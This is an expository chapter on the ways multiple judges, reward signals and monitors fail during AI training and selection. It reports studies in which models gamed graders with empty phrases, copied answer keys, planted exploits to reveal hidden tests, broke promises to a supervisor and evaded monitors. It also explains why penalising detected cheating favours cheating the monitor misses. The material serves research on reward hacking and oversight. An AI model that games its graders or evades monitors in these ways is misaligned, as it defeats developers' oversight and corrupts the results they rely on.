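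In this illustration, the chosen answer still gets better as K grows, even though its score becomes more misleading. Rare, large errors can produce the worst form of over-optimisation, in which true quality falls. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that adds ten points to every judge's score. The trick adds only about 0.1 to the variance of the error, so a developer checking a modest sample could easily miss it. But a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one such answer, which would almost certainly win. With unlimited judges and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives a bound of 2.9 for the measured variance of 0.6, but the average overstatement would be more than six. The formula fails because the trick violates its assumption about extreme errors. Afrin and Shihab warn that measuring the variance is not enough to show that this assumption holds.

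### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared error

A developer might hope to find shared errors by studying the judges' scores closely. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further information. Take any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Now imagine that each answer's true quality is q + h instead of q, and that the shared error is s − h instead of s. The score that judge i gives is then

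(q + h) + (s − h) + dᵢ = q + s + dᵢ,

which is the same as before. Every score matches in the two cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can tell them apart.

Suppose three judges give a long answer 9, 8 and 9 and a short answer 7, 6 and 7. The long answer may be two points better, or the two answers may be equally good and every judge may be adding two points for length.

Disagreement between judges reveals only their separate errors. In the same model, the expected variance of the scores around the panel's mean is

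((n − 1)/n) Var(d),

which does not contain s at all. Consider two panels of four judges, each with a total error variance of 1. In the first, 0.9 of the variance is shared, and in the second none is. The second panel disagrees ten times as much, with an expected variance of 0.75 compared with 0.075. But the variance of its mean error is only 0.25, compared with 0.925 for the first. A developer who trusted the panel with less disagreement would choose the worse one.

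This is consistent with Kohli's finding that unanimous verdicts were more accurate. Separate errors were common on those items, and unanimity makes them less likely, but it gives no evidence against an error that all the judges share. Kohli could find the 9.1% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong only because people had labelled the same items. Similarly, experts on the Amazon project corrected the labels the panel disputed, so by the researchers' estimate almost all the remaining errors are in labels the panel had accepted.

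A developer therefore needs either reliable assumptions about how the judges err or an outside check on quality. One possible check is to estimate each judge's error by subtracting a stronger model's score from the judge's score. Any random error in the stronger model's score then appears in every estimate and looks like an error the judges share. In one of Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the mean error had a true variance of 0.625, but a check with an error variance of 1 raised the estimated variance to 1.626. If the stronger model shares a mistake with the judges, the subtraction cancels it and makes the panel look better than it is.

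Two outside checks can remove the first problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The developer estimates the judges' errors separately with each check, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of estimates, where the checks' random errors cancel on average. In the simulation, this gave 0.623, very close to the true value.

Independent checks are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible checks. The models' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite answers. Mathematics problems also have exact answers to compare with, which open-ended prompts lack.

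### A small test on real models

Afrin and Shihab's main test of selection used school mathematics problems, so they could check every answer exactly. A very small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem. The judges were five reward models, which the researchers combined into all 31 possible panels. They reserved 120 problems for the final test.

At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the test problems. Selecting by the mean score of all five judges gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panel also overstated the quality of its chosen answers less than the average single judge did, and the statistical evidence for this was much stronger. No other aggregation rule reliably beat the mean, though the minimum gave a correct answer for 10.8%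 of the problems.

The panel therefore helped, but it missed most of the correct answers that the search had found. An earlier experiment with the same kinds of judges estimated that four of them were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. That estimate used another reward model to measure quality, so some of the error the judges appeared to share may have come from that model.

The main test covers one task and one weak model, which succeeded on only about 3% of its attempts. It gives little evidence about panels of prompted frontier models, or about a policy that learns from the scores over many rounds of training. Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the panel's overstatement, using exact answers as one outside check and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, this limit was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores.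 They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

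## Different proxies added into one score

The judges on a panel all score the same quality, but many training rewards add up scores for different qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, whether the sources support it, how many resources it took to produce and how well it reads. A system can then do badly on one proxy and make up the difference on the others.

### A search agent with good habits and wrong answers

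Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. With a reward for correctness alone, the agent often guessed from memory or made many pointless searches. Verma therefore tried a weighted sum of five parts:

reward = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions.

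F1 measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer. The three penalties are for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions, averaged over several test sets. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, grounding was about 88%, and the agent was making only about one search per question, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302 the run collapsed, with outputs hitting the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again by step 1,416.

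Verma blames the structure of the reward. A wrong answer could still earn every point except those for correctness if it was well grounded, efficient and properly formatted.

This differs from a shared error. When the cleaning robot hid dirt under the carpet, all three signals gave the dirty room a 9. The search agent's reward can fail even if every signal is accurate. A wrong answer can correctly get an F1 score of zero while good habits correctly earn high scores on the other signals, and those scores can offset the zero in the sum. This failure is easier to find than a shared error, where every score looks good. Verma recommends logging each part of the reward separately, which would show one score falling as the total rises.

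### An honest attempt and a showy one

Suppose an agent earns one point for a correct answer and a separate behaviour score that doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. An honest attempt is correct 30% of the time and scores 0.5 for behaviour. A showy attempt, full of citations and neatly formatted, is correct 5% of the time and scores 1.0 for behaviour.

| Attempt | Expected correctness | Behaviour | Sum | Behaviour counted only if correct |
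|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.45 |
| Showy | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.05 × (1 + 1) = 0.10 |

The showy attempt has the higher sum. If behaviour counts only when the answer is correct, the honest attempt wins easily.

A smaller weight on behaviour would also work here. If the weight is w, the honest attempt has the higher sum when 0.3 + 0.5w exceeds 0.05 + w, which is true for any w below 0.5. But on a harder question, where honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, w has to be below 0.1. A weight that is safe for easy questions can reward showiness on hard ones, and the developer usually has to choose one weight for both.

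### Why the easier reward tends to win

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for a simple model with two yes-or-no rewards. Suppose an answer earns one point for being correct and one for being short. A careful strategy is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. A lazy strategy is always short and is correct 10% of the time. The careful strategy averages 1.01 points and the lazy one 1.10, so the lazy strategy scores higher even though it is wrong 90% of the time.

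The theorem concerns GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. In an idealised version without sampling noise, training always ends with the lazy strategy, even if the model starts out strongly favouring the careful one. This holds for any aggregation rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher score for one success than for none. The theorem does not apply to the minimum, which is zero unless both rewards are earned. But the minimum is also zero for a correct answer that is too long, so it can leave a model with little to learn from.

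Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and programming. Models rewarded for brevity ended up giving only a guess. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, one model answered "1" with no working; the correct answer is 4. Models rewarded for fast programs wrote programs that exited immediately. Lowering the weight of the easier reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

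The damage is sometimes smaller. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, training lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 50.2% and the share of over-long answers from 85.6% to 2.1%. But accuracy rose by one to three percentage points on three of the four other mathematics tests. Reducing the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of over-long answers, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

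Liu and colleagues also propose rescaling each reward separately before adding them. GRPO normally rescales the total, so if one of two answers scores 0, their advantages are about −0.7 and 0.7 whether the other earns one reward or both. With separate rescaling, an answer that earns both rewards gets twice the advantage it would get for earning one. This raised AIME accuracy to 53.1%, still below the starting model's.

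Rescaling does not give the more important reward more weight. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a smaller model's length score reached the maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness dropped. Li and colleagues report that an earlier method of separate rescaling collapses in the same way as a plain sum. Verma tried four versions of rescaling on the search agent, and none beat a reward that put correctness first. One reason Verma gives is that when every signal has the same spread, a penalty for repeated searches has as much influence as correctness.

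### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is correct

Verma's solution was to multiply the other signals by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding and penalties), with the same σ as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma chose a smooth gate so that partly correct answers would still get some credit for good habits.

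The best evidence for gating comes from the other two studies. Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at least one of four attempts was correct on 58.1% of problems, compared with 22.0% when they added the rewards. The answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. When Liu and colleagues made the length reward conditional, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with ordinary GRPO, and from 53.1% to 57.7% with separate rescaling. But over-long answers also became more common, rising from 2.1% to 29.2% with ordinary GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with separate rescaling. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy also fell by about a point on three of the other four tests.

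Verma's own evidence does not fully support the book's claim that gating stopped the hacking. In a later comparison, a run without the gate survived but performed worse. The best gated agent's absolute performance is also uncertain, because its average was 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, both with 500 questions per test set.

A gate can also cause new problems. If a model almost never answers correctly, the gate stays closed and the model learns nothing from the other signals. Verma suggests training such a model on worked examples first, or giving partial credit. A closed gate cancels penalties as well as rewards, so under Verma's formula a completely wrong answer gets the same score after one search as after twenty. For longer tasks, such as filling in web forms, Verma recommends leaving penalties for unsafe actions, invalid commands and loops outside the gate.

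A gate does not always favour the honest attempt either. If honest attempts in the earlier example were correct 6% of the time and showy ones still 5%, the gated rewards would be 0.09 for honest attempts and 0.10 for showy ones, so the showy attempts would win again. Because the showy attempt's behaviour score is twice as high, the honest attempt wins at every weight only if it is correct at least twice as often.

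The whole score now depends on the correctness check. Fooling the check adds one point in the plain sum, but with the gate it also releases the behaviour score, so a showy answer gains two. If some trick got wrong answers past the check half the time, a showy answer using it would score 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 on average, more than double the honest attempt's 0.45. The arithmetic checker that accepted any answer containing "python" would have let wrong answers through this gate too. Verma's check, F1, is only a proxy, and the agent could raise it by guessing better without learning to search.

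Li and colleagues suggest choosing which reward should control the gate by training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least. Their reasoning is that an easily exploited reward quickly moves the model towards a shortcut. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested, but it is only a rule of thumb, because a reward that the model can hardly ever earn would also change it very little.

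### Two reward functions that conflict

A gate needs one signal that the designer trusts more than the others. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider what to do when there is no such signal. In their opening example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A system that learns from her words and one that learns from her choices will infer conflicting rewards, and at least one system will be confidently wrong.

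They propose keeping a range of possible reward functions, each with a probability, so that an agent can act on what is clear and ask about the rest. Each reward function gives a weight to every feature of the world, such as the number of cakes. They want the range to meet four requirements:

- It includes every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
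- It includes compromises between the two sources' trade-offs, such as intermediate views on how much money an hour of Alice's time is worth.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, the reward functions in the range mostly lead to it too. In the strongest version, this applies to each feature separately.
- The behaviours that the two sources recommend are about equally common.

Averaging the two rewards fails the strong version of the third requirement. The paper's example has three options and three features. The following cleaning task, with invented numbers, works the same way. One reward counts only clean floors and the other counts only clean windows, so neither depends on the vase.

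| Plan | Floor | Windows | Vase | First reward | Second reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Intact | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | Intact | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 9 | Broken | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A robot that follows the first reward chooses plan A, and one that follows the second chooses plan B. Both plans leave the vase intact. A robot that follows the average of the two rewards chooses plan C, which breaks the vase.

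Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, combines behaviours instead of weights. It first simulates two agents, each pursuing one of the rewards. It then mixes their behaviour in a random proportion and uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find a reward function that would produce the mixture. Repeating this many times gives the range of reward functions. In the cleaning task, every reward function in the range leads to plan A, plan B or a mixture of them, so the vase survives.

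The method guarantees that an agent following any reward function in the range does at least as well, measured by the true reward, as it would by following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee covers only the environment in which the designers combined the rewards.

The method's choice is better only if someone cares about the vase. If nobody does, plan C is best, but the method has ruled it out. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that designers adjust a reward until the resulting behaviour looks right, so the designers probably wanted any feature that both behaviours preserve.

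That assumption backfires when both sources lead to the same bad behaviour. Suppose plans A and B both involve sweeping dirt under the carpet. Every reward function in the range then leads the robot to do this, so it has no uncertainty that might prompt it to ask. The guarantee still holds, but it offers very little protection because both sources lead to a dirty room. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their third requirement can cause this problem, and that the more a range takes from its sources, the less it protects against their mistakes.

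They also offer a more cautious variant that meets the first two requirements but only the weakest form of the third. It mixes behaviours from every reward function that can be built by taking each weight from one source or the other. This can recover the right reward if one source is wrong about cakes and the other about toast. But if both sources give cakes the same wrong weight, so does every combination.

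The method is more useful when the sources conflict. In a small simulated kitchen, one reward favoured cake and the other toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined their method with a planner that avoids closing off options. The agent usually made dough, which both dishes need, and then stopped, but it sometimes did nothing. When the two rewards were simply added, the agent always made toast, which had the larger weight.

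### Giving less weight to signals that agree

Another way to combine many proxies is to adjust their weights automatically. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical question-answering model from Alibaba whose rewards cover honesty, usefulness, user feedback, citations and formatting. The researchers first tried to make every signal contribute equally to the total. Formatting was easy to learn, so its score rose quickly, and the system shifted weight from formatting to medical reasoning. The model was not yet ready to learn the reasoning, and it forgot the formatting. The weights then swung back, and the cycle repeated.

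Their second scheme raises a signal's weight when the model is far below its target score or does badly on it. It also multiplies each weight by a factor that penalises redundancy:

factor for signal k = 1 / (1 + Σ |correlation of k's scores with signal j's scores|), summed over all other signals j.

This works well for several similar format checkers, the case it was designed for. Three identical checkers correlate perfectly, so each gets a factor of 1/3 and together they count as one. A signal uncorrelated with them keeps its full weight.

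But scores also correlate when signals are right about the same answers. Suppose three signals each measure correctness with a small independent error. If correctness has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.25, any two of the signals correlate at 1/1.25 = 0.8. Each gets a factor of 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.8), or about 0.38. A fourth signal that outputs random numbers correlates with none of them, so it gets a factor of 1. The three good signals have a combined factor of about 1.15, barely more than the random signal's 1. If they became perfectly accurate, their combined factor would fall to 1.

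The formula measures how similar the scores are, not how similar their errors are. Kohli could measure the similarity of the errors only with human labels. Because it uses an absolute value, the formula also treats completeness and brevity as redundant if their scores are strongly opposed, even though they push the model in opposite directions.

Xu and colleagues' results don't show whether the redundancy factor helped. Senior physicians compared answers to 100 hard cases without knowing which system wrote them. They found 9 severe errors with the second scheme and 21 with equal contributions, but the two schemes differ in several ways. When Xu and colleagues removed only the redundancy factor, the honesty score improved more slowly and the user-feedback score ended lower. But the factor can only shrink weights, so removing it increased them as well as changing their balance. Both scores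 also came from reward models used in training, not from physicians.

### Adding a monitor to a crude check

Grading against an answer key shows whether an agent's answer is correct but not how the agent got it, so an agent that finds the key and copies from it gets full marks. A developer can add a monitor, such as a language model that reads the log of the agent's actions and reasoning and looks for cheating. The monitor adds information that the answer key lacks, because copying is often obvious from the log.

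If the developer adds the monitor's score to the total, an agent can cheat, lose the monitor's points and still keep the points for a correct answer. Cancelling the whole reward when the monitor finds cheating prevents this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, copying always produces the correct answer, honest work succeeds 30% of the time, and the monitor catches a proportion c of copying. Copying then earns 1 − c on average, so honest work earns more only if the monitor catches more than 70% of cases. If honest work succeeds 5% of the time, the monitor has to catch more than 95%. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so copying earns more unless the monitor catches every case.

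Penalising detected copying can remove the incentive to copy. If copying scores −1 when detected, its expected score is 1 − 2c, where c is the fraction of copying the monitor catches. A monitor that catches more than half therefore makes the expected score negative, so copying is not worthwhile even on an impossible task. The developer can also let the agent report that a task is impossible and reward correct reports, so that the agent can score on these tasks honestly.

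The key, the monitor and the penalty still add up to a single reward, and training still favours whatever earns it. The proportion c is an average over the kinds of copying the agent does now. Training makes the kinds that escape the monitor more common, so a monitor that catches 95% of copying at the start may catch far less later. Developers can label these new kinds and retrain the monitor, but people have to check at least the unclear cases, and the agent can produce new attempts as fast as its computers allow.

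## Training a model against several graders

Best-of-K selection doesn't change the model that writes the answers. If one answer in a thousand contains a trick that fools every grader, a set of eight answers will include it on about 0.8% of prompts, and the chance is no higher on the next prompt. Reinforcement learning updates the model after each round to make high-scoring answers more likely, so a trick that earns extra reward turns up more often in the next round, and training reinforces it again.

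### How a rare trick becomes routine

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states that training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected. How likely the pattern was to begin with also matters.

A simplified model shows how quickly a trick can spread. Let p be the share of answers that use the trick, Δ the extra reward it earns compared with the policy's other answers, and η the speed of learning. Each round multiplies the odds of the trick by the same factor:

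p′/(1 − p′) = e^(ηΔ) × p/(1 − p).

Suppose the factor is 2 and the trick starts in one answer in 1,000. After ten rounds about half the answers use it, and after twenty rounds 99.9% do. If all the graders overrate the trick by the same amount, Δ does not depend on the number of graders.

In real training, a trick that never appears in the sampled answers cannot spread, and a very rare one may spread slowly at first because few samples contain it. A penalty on drift can also stop a trick from spreading before it dominates the model's answers.

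### Four evaluators that the same answers fooled

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on grade-school mathematics using a reward from an evaluator model rather than a reward for matching the correct answers. The evaluator read each problem and solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model graded itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did in a run that used the correct answers.

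They then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic. Some contained empty assertions that logic allowed no other answer, and others repeated the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts think these solutions exploited acquiescence bias, a tendency to say yes regardless of the question.

They added three evaluators from other developers (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo-Base) to test whether a group would be harder to fool. These three did not change during training. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but the same late collapse followed, and the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators scored highly.

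This result is more striking because the scores were combined by averaging their logarithms, which gives a lot of influence to an evaluator that firmly rejects an answer. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is about 0.75, but the average logarithm is the same as if all four had given it 0.31. An answer that all four rated at 0.5 would score higher. The policy therefore could not have gained much from a trick that one evaluator confidently rejected.

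However, the group of evaluators was not strong. The policy had already learned to fool itself when it was the only evaluator, and accuracy had also declined late in training when SmolLM3 was the only evaluator. Larger judges might have taken longer to fool, although *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges from several developers accept some answers with no content.

### One correct answer in a hundred

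Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they went back to self-evaluation and showed the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined slightly but did not collapse when it had answers to only 1%. Showing the evaluator a few correct answers therefore did more to prevent the collapse than adding three evaluators.

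They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest solution gets a "Yes" probability of 0.95 and a trick raises this to 0.99. The trick gains about 0.04 on each problem, or 4.1 over 99 problems. On the hundredth problem the evaluator has the correct answer and gives the trick a probability of 0.01, so the trick loses about 4.6, more than it gained on the other 99. This works only because the policy cannot distinguish the hundredth problem from the others. Their training method also helps by omitting GRPO's usual rescaling, which would have shrunk the large loss to the same scale as the small gains.

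Asking an evaluator a different question can also supply information that adding evaluators cannot. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave models the correct answer with each training problem and a random answer with each test problem. Models that had been rewarded for correctness tended to justify whatever answer they were given. For another model, the evaluator was asked during training whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even a wrong one. That model solved more than 80% of the test problems despite the misleading answers. In the group experiment, all four evaluators had answered the same question, so they were closer to copies than to different proxies.

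### A policy that works out what the grader wants

Empty phrases are a fixed trick, and a developer who notices them can train the evaluators to reject them. A policy could also learn a more general habit, called reward-seeking, of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. This could satisfy almost any grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model whose goal is to help behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

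Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, papers and memos. One copy learned that an automatic grader at OpenAI rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

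grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points, which means the model follows the grader. A negative gap means it follows the users.

Their fuller account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains why the documents set two authorities against each other. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then adopted the style a fictional EU law required, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law. Likewise, if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model that adopted the grader's style might be trying to please users. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognised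 this as a test.

The researchers checked the method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

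The main experiment used several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three choices of style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The gap changed less or not at all when the documents set users, leadership and the fictional EU law against one another, so training had mainly increased the grader's influence.

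A similar experiment tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that the task required it. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
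|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion did not make the model less honest than it already was. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

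Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The o3 result comes from one run and mostly concerns coding. Højmark and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that some difference between the documents favoured one authority. Nor does the experiment distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval in itself and one that uses it to protect another goal. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

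### Signs of the habit in companies' own reports

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other companies' training runs and from outside evaluations. Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their output to suit it. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model had apparently been using that representation to earn reward.

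The evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

These examples show that models can keep thinking about graders during training runs at leading companies, and that their written reasoning reveals only part of this thinking. The examples do not show whether scoring the same answer with several graders would have made such thinking more or less common.

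### Why varied training might encourage reward-seeking

The usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong proxy is to add training tasks where the proxy and the true objective diverge. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on a reward-seeker. If the model correctly predicts what the new grader rewards, it scores well on the new tasks too, so training does not correct its reward-seeking.

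More varied tasks might even help reward-seeking spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments (kinds of task together with their ways of scoring).

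An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests a mechanism. It divides a policy's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that use task-specific methods. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more often the policy uses it. Practice in one environment partly carries over to others.

A simplified calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose a policy makes T attempts with some strategy, divided equally among N environments, and that an attempt in one environment is worth a fraction c of an attempt in another. The useful practice in each environment is

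T × (1 + (N − 1)c) / N.

The table uses T = 1,000 and invented values of c.

| Environments | Practice with a task-specific method, c = 0.05 | Practice with a general strategy, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 145 | 550 |
| 100 | 60 | 505 |

Reward-seeking and the task-specific method get equal practice in a single environment, but with a hundred environments reward-seeking gets more than eight times as much, because most of what the policy learns about a task-specific method is useful in only one of them. In *Physics of RL*, training on enough different environments can therefore make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at first, provided that it gives better results on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the task-specific methods do.

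The toy model has not been tested experimentally, and its author describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at the task itself does nothing to improve reward-seeking attempts. A reader raises a separate objection that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks but is not reward-seeking. Variety may favour careful reading and sound reasoning for the same reason, and the argument does not establish which general strategy will prevail.

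### Several graders for the same task

Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Apollo Research tested what happens when several graders score one task, and what their results imply for that case depends on how the developer uses the graders. If the same four graders score every answer and a fixed rule combines their scores, the policy is trained on a single reward function. It can learn one style of answer that scores well without representing any grader. This is enough to explain the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed, because a stock phrase scores well whether or not the policy represents the reason.

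A policy gains more from working out which grader it has when the graders change from task to task, because a fixed style then fails with some of them. It can do this only if something in the prompt or the files identifies the grader. Otherwise, it can aim only for what the graders tend to reward on average.

Varied graders also reduce the reward from each trick. Suppose a trick adds five points to one grader's score but takes a point off every other grader's, and the reward is the mean. The trick then raises the reward by five points with one grader, by one point with three, and not at all with six. In the earlier formula, cutting the gain from five points to one makes the trick take five times as long to spread, so a developer who stops training in time may never see it. Adding graders can therefore be worthwhile even when it cannot prevent an eventual collapse.

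Tricks that fool every grader keep their full advantage, as does a policy that can satisfy each grader in turn. Honest work does too, since any grader that roughly tracks quality will reward it. Once tricks that fool only some graders no longer earn much reward, honest work competes mainly with strategies that satisfy them all. It probably does best on tasks the policy can already solve, where reasoning about the graders takes effort and adds little. The policy has much more to gain from finding out what the graders check when it can rarely solve the task.

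Reward-seeking could make an extra grader look unusually effective. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so adding an honesty grader to its coding tasks might have greatly improved its behaviour. But the developers could infer little from that improvement about what the model would do when it believed that nothing was scoring its honesty. A held-out grader has the same weakness if the model recognises the test and can guess what the grader rewards.

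### Using a monitor without rewarding evasion

When developers add a monitor as a second grader and penalise the cheating it detects, training favours the cheating it misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites policies that learned hacks too subtle for an AI judge to notice, and others that impersonated the judge.

In their alternative, GRAFT, training changes only a designated set of parameters when the monitor detects a hack, and the developers delete those parameters afterwards. The policy therefore has no penalty to avoid by fooling the monitor. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, deleting these parameters prevented reward hacks while the models still learned the intended task.

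It also prevented some hacks that the monitors could not detect, possibly because similar hacks came to rely on the same parameters. If so, the monitors need to catch only some examples of each kind. A hack that no monitor ever flags, and that has little in common with the flagged ones, would probably remain in the model.

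## Several sensors on one object, and tampering with all of them

Judges and reward models read the same answer, so one trick in its wording can fool all of them. Sensors on a physical object can measure very different properties. A camera detects the light from a diamond and a scale measures its weight, so a trick that fools the camera may leave the scale's reading correct.

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, introduced a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge with the example of an AI system that operates a vault and has to keep a diamond safe inside it. Its owners judge its plans by what a camera will show afterwards. A plan that protects the diamond produces the right picture, but so does a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may know which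 of these will happen, since it has to work out a plan's effects to predict the picture, and the owners want it to tell them.

The owners can train the AI to answer questions about the diamond, but only on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. This training might produce an AI that reports what it knows. It might instead produce what the researchers called a human simulator, an AI that answers with what a person would conclude from the camera. Both AIs give the same answers in every case the owners can check, but their answers differ when something has fooled the camera.

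An obvious remedy is to install more sensors, such as a scale, a microphone and cameras at other angles.

### Sensors kept out of training

Christiano discusses one version of this remedy in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). The owners install a second set of sensors and never train the AI to predict its readings. People check these held-out readings before deciding the right answer to a training question, so they may notice tampering that the first set missed.

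Machine-learning researchers use test sets for a similar reason. They check the finished model on examples kept out of training, because a model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on new ones. Likewise, a system that has only learned to hold a photograph in front of one camera will fail when its owners look through another.

A held-out sensor differs from a test set in two ways. First, a test set exposes a model that has learned something too narrow, but a system that can make the whole room look right has learned something broad, and it may pass the held-out check for the same reason a good model passes a test. Second, a model can't alter its test set, but a held-out sensor is often in the same room as the system it checks, so the system may be able to tamper with it.

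*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists three ways to discover a failure that none of the existing measurements detects: adding a new monitor, noticing the harm the failure causes, or inspecting the outputs directly. A held-out sensor is a new monitor that the owners install in advance.

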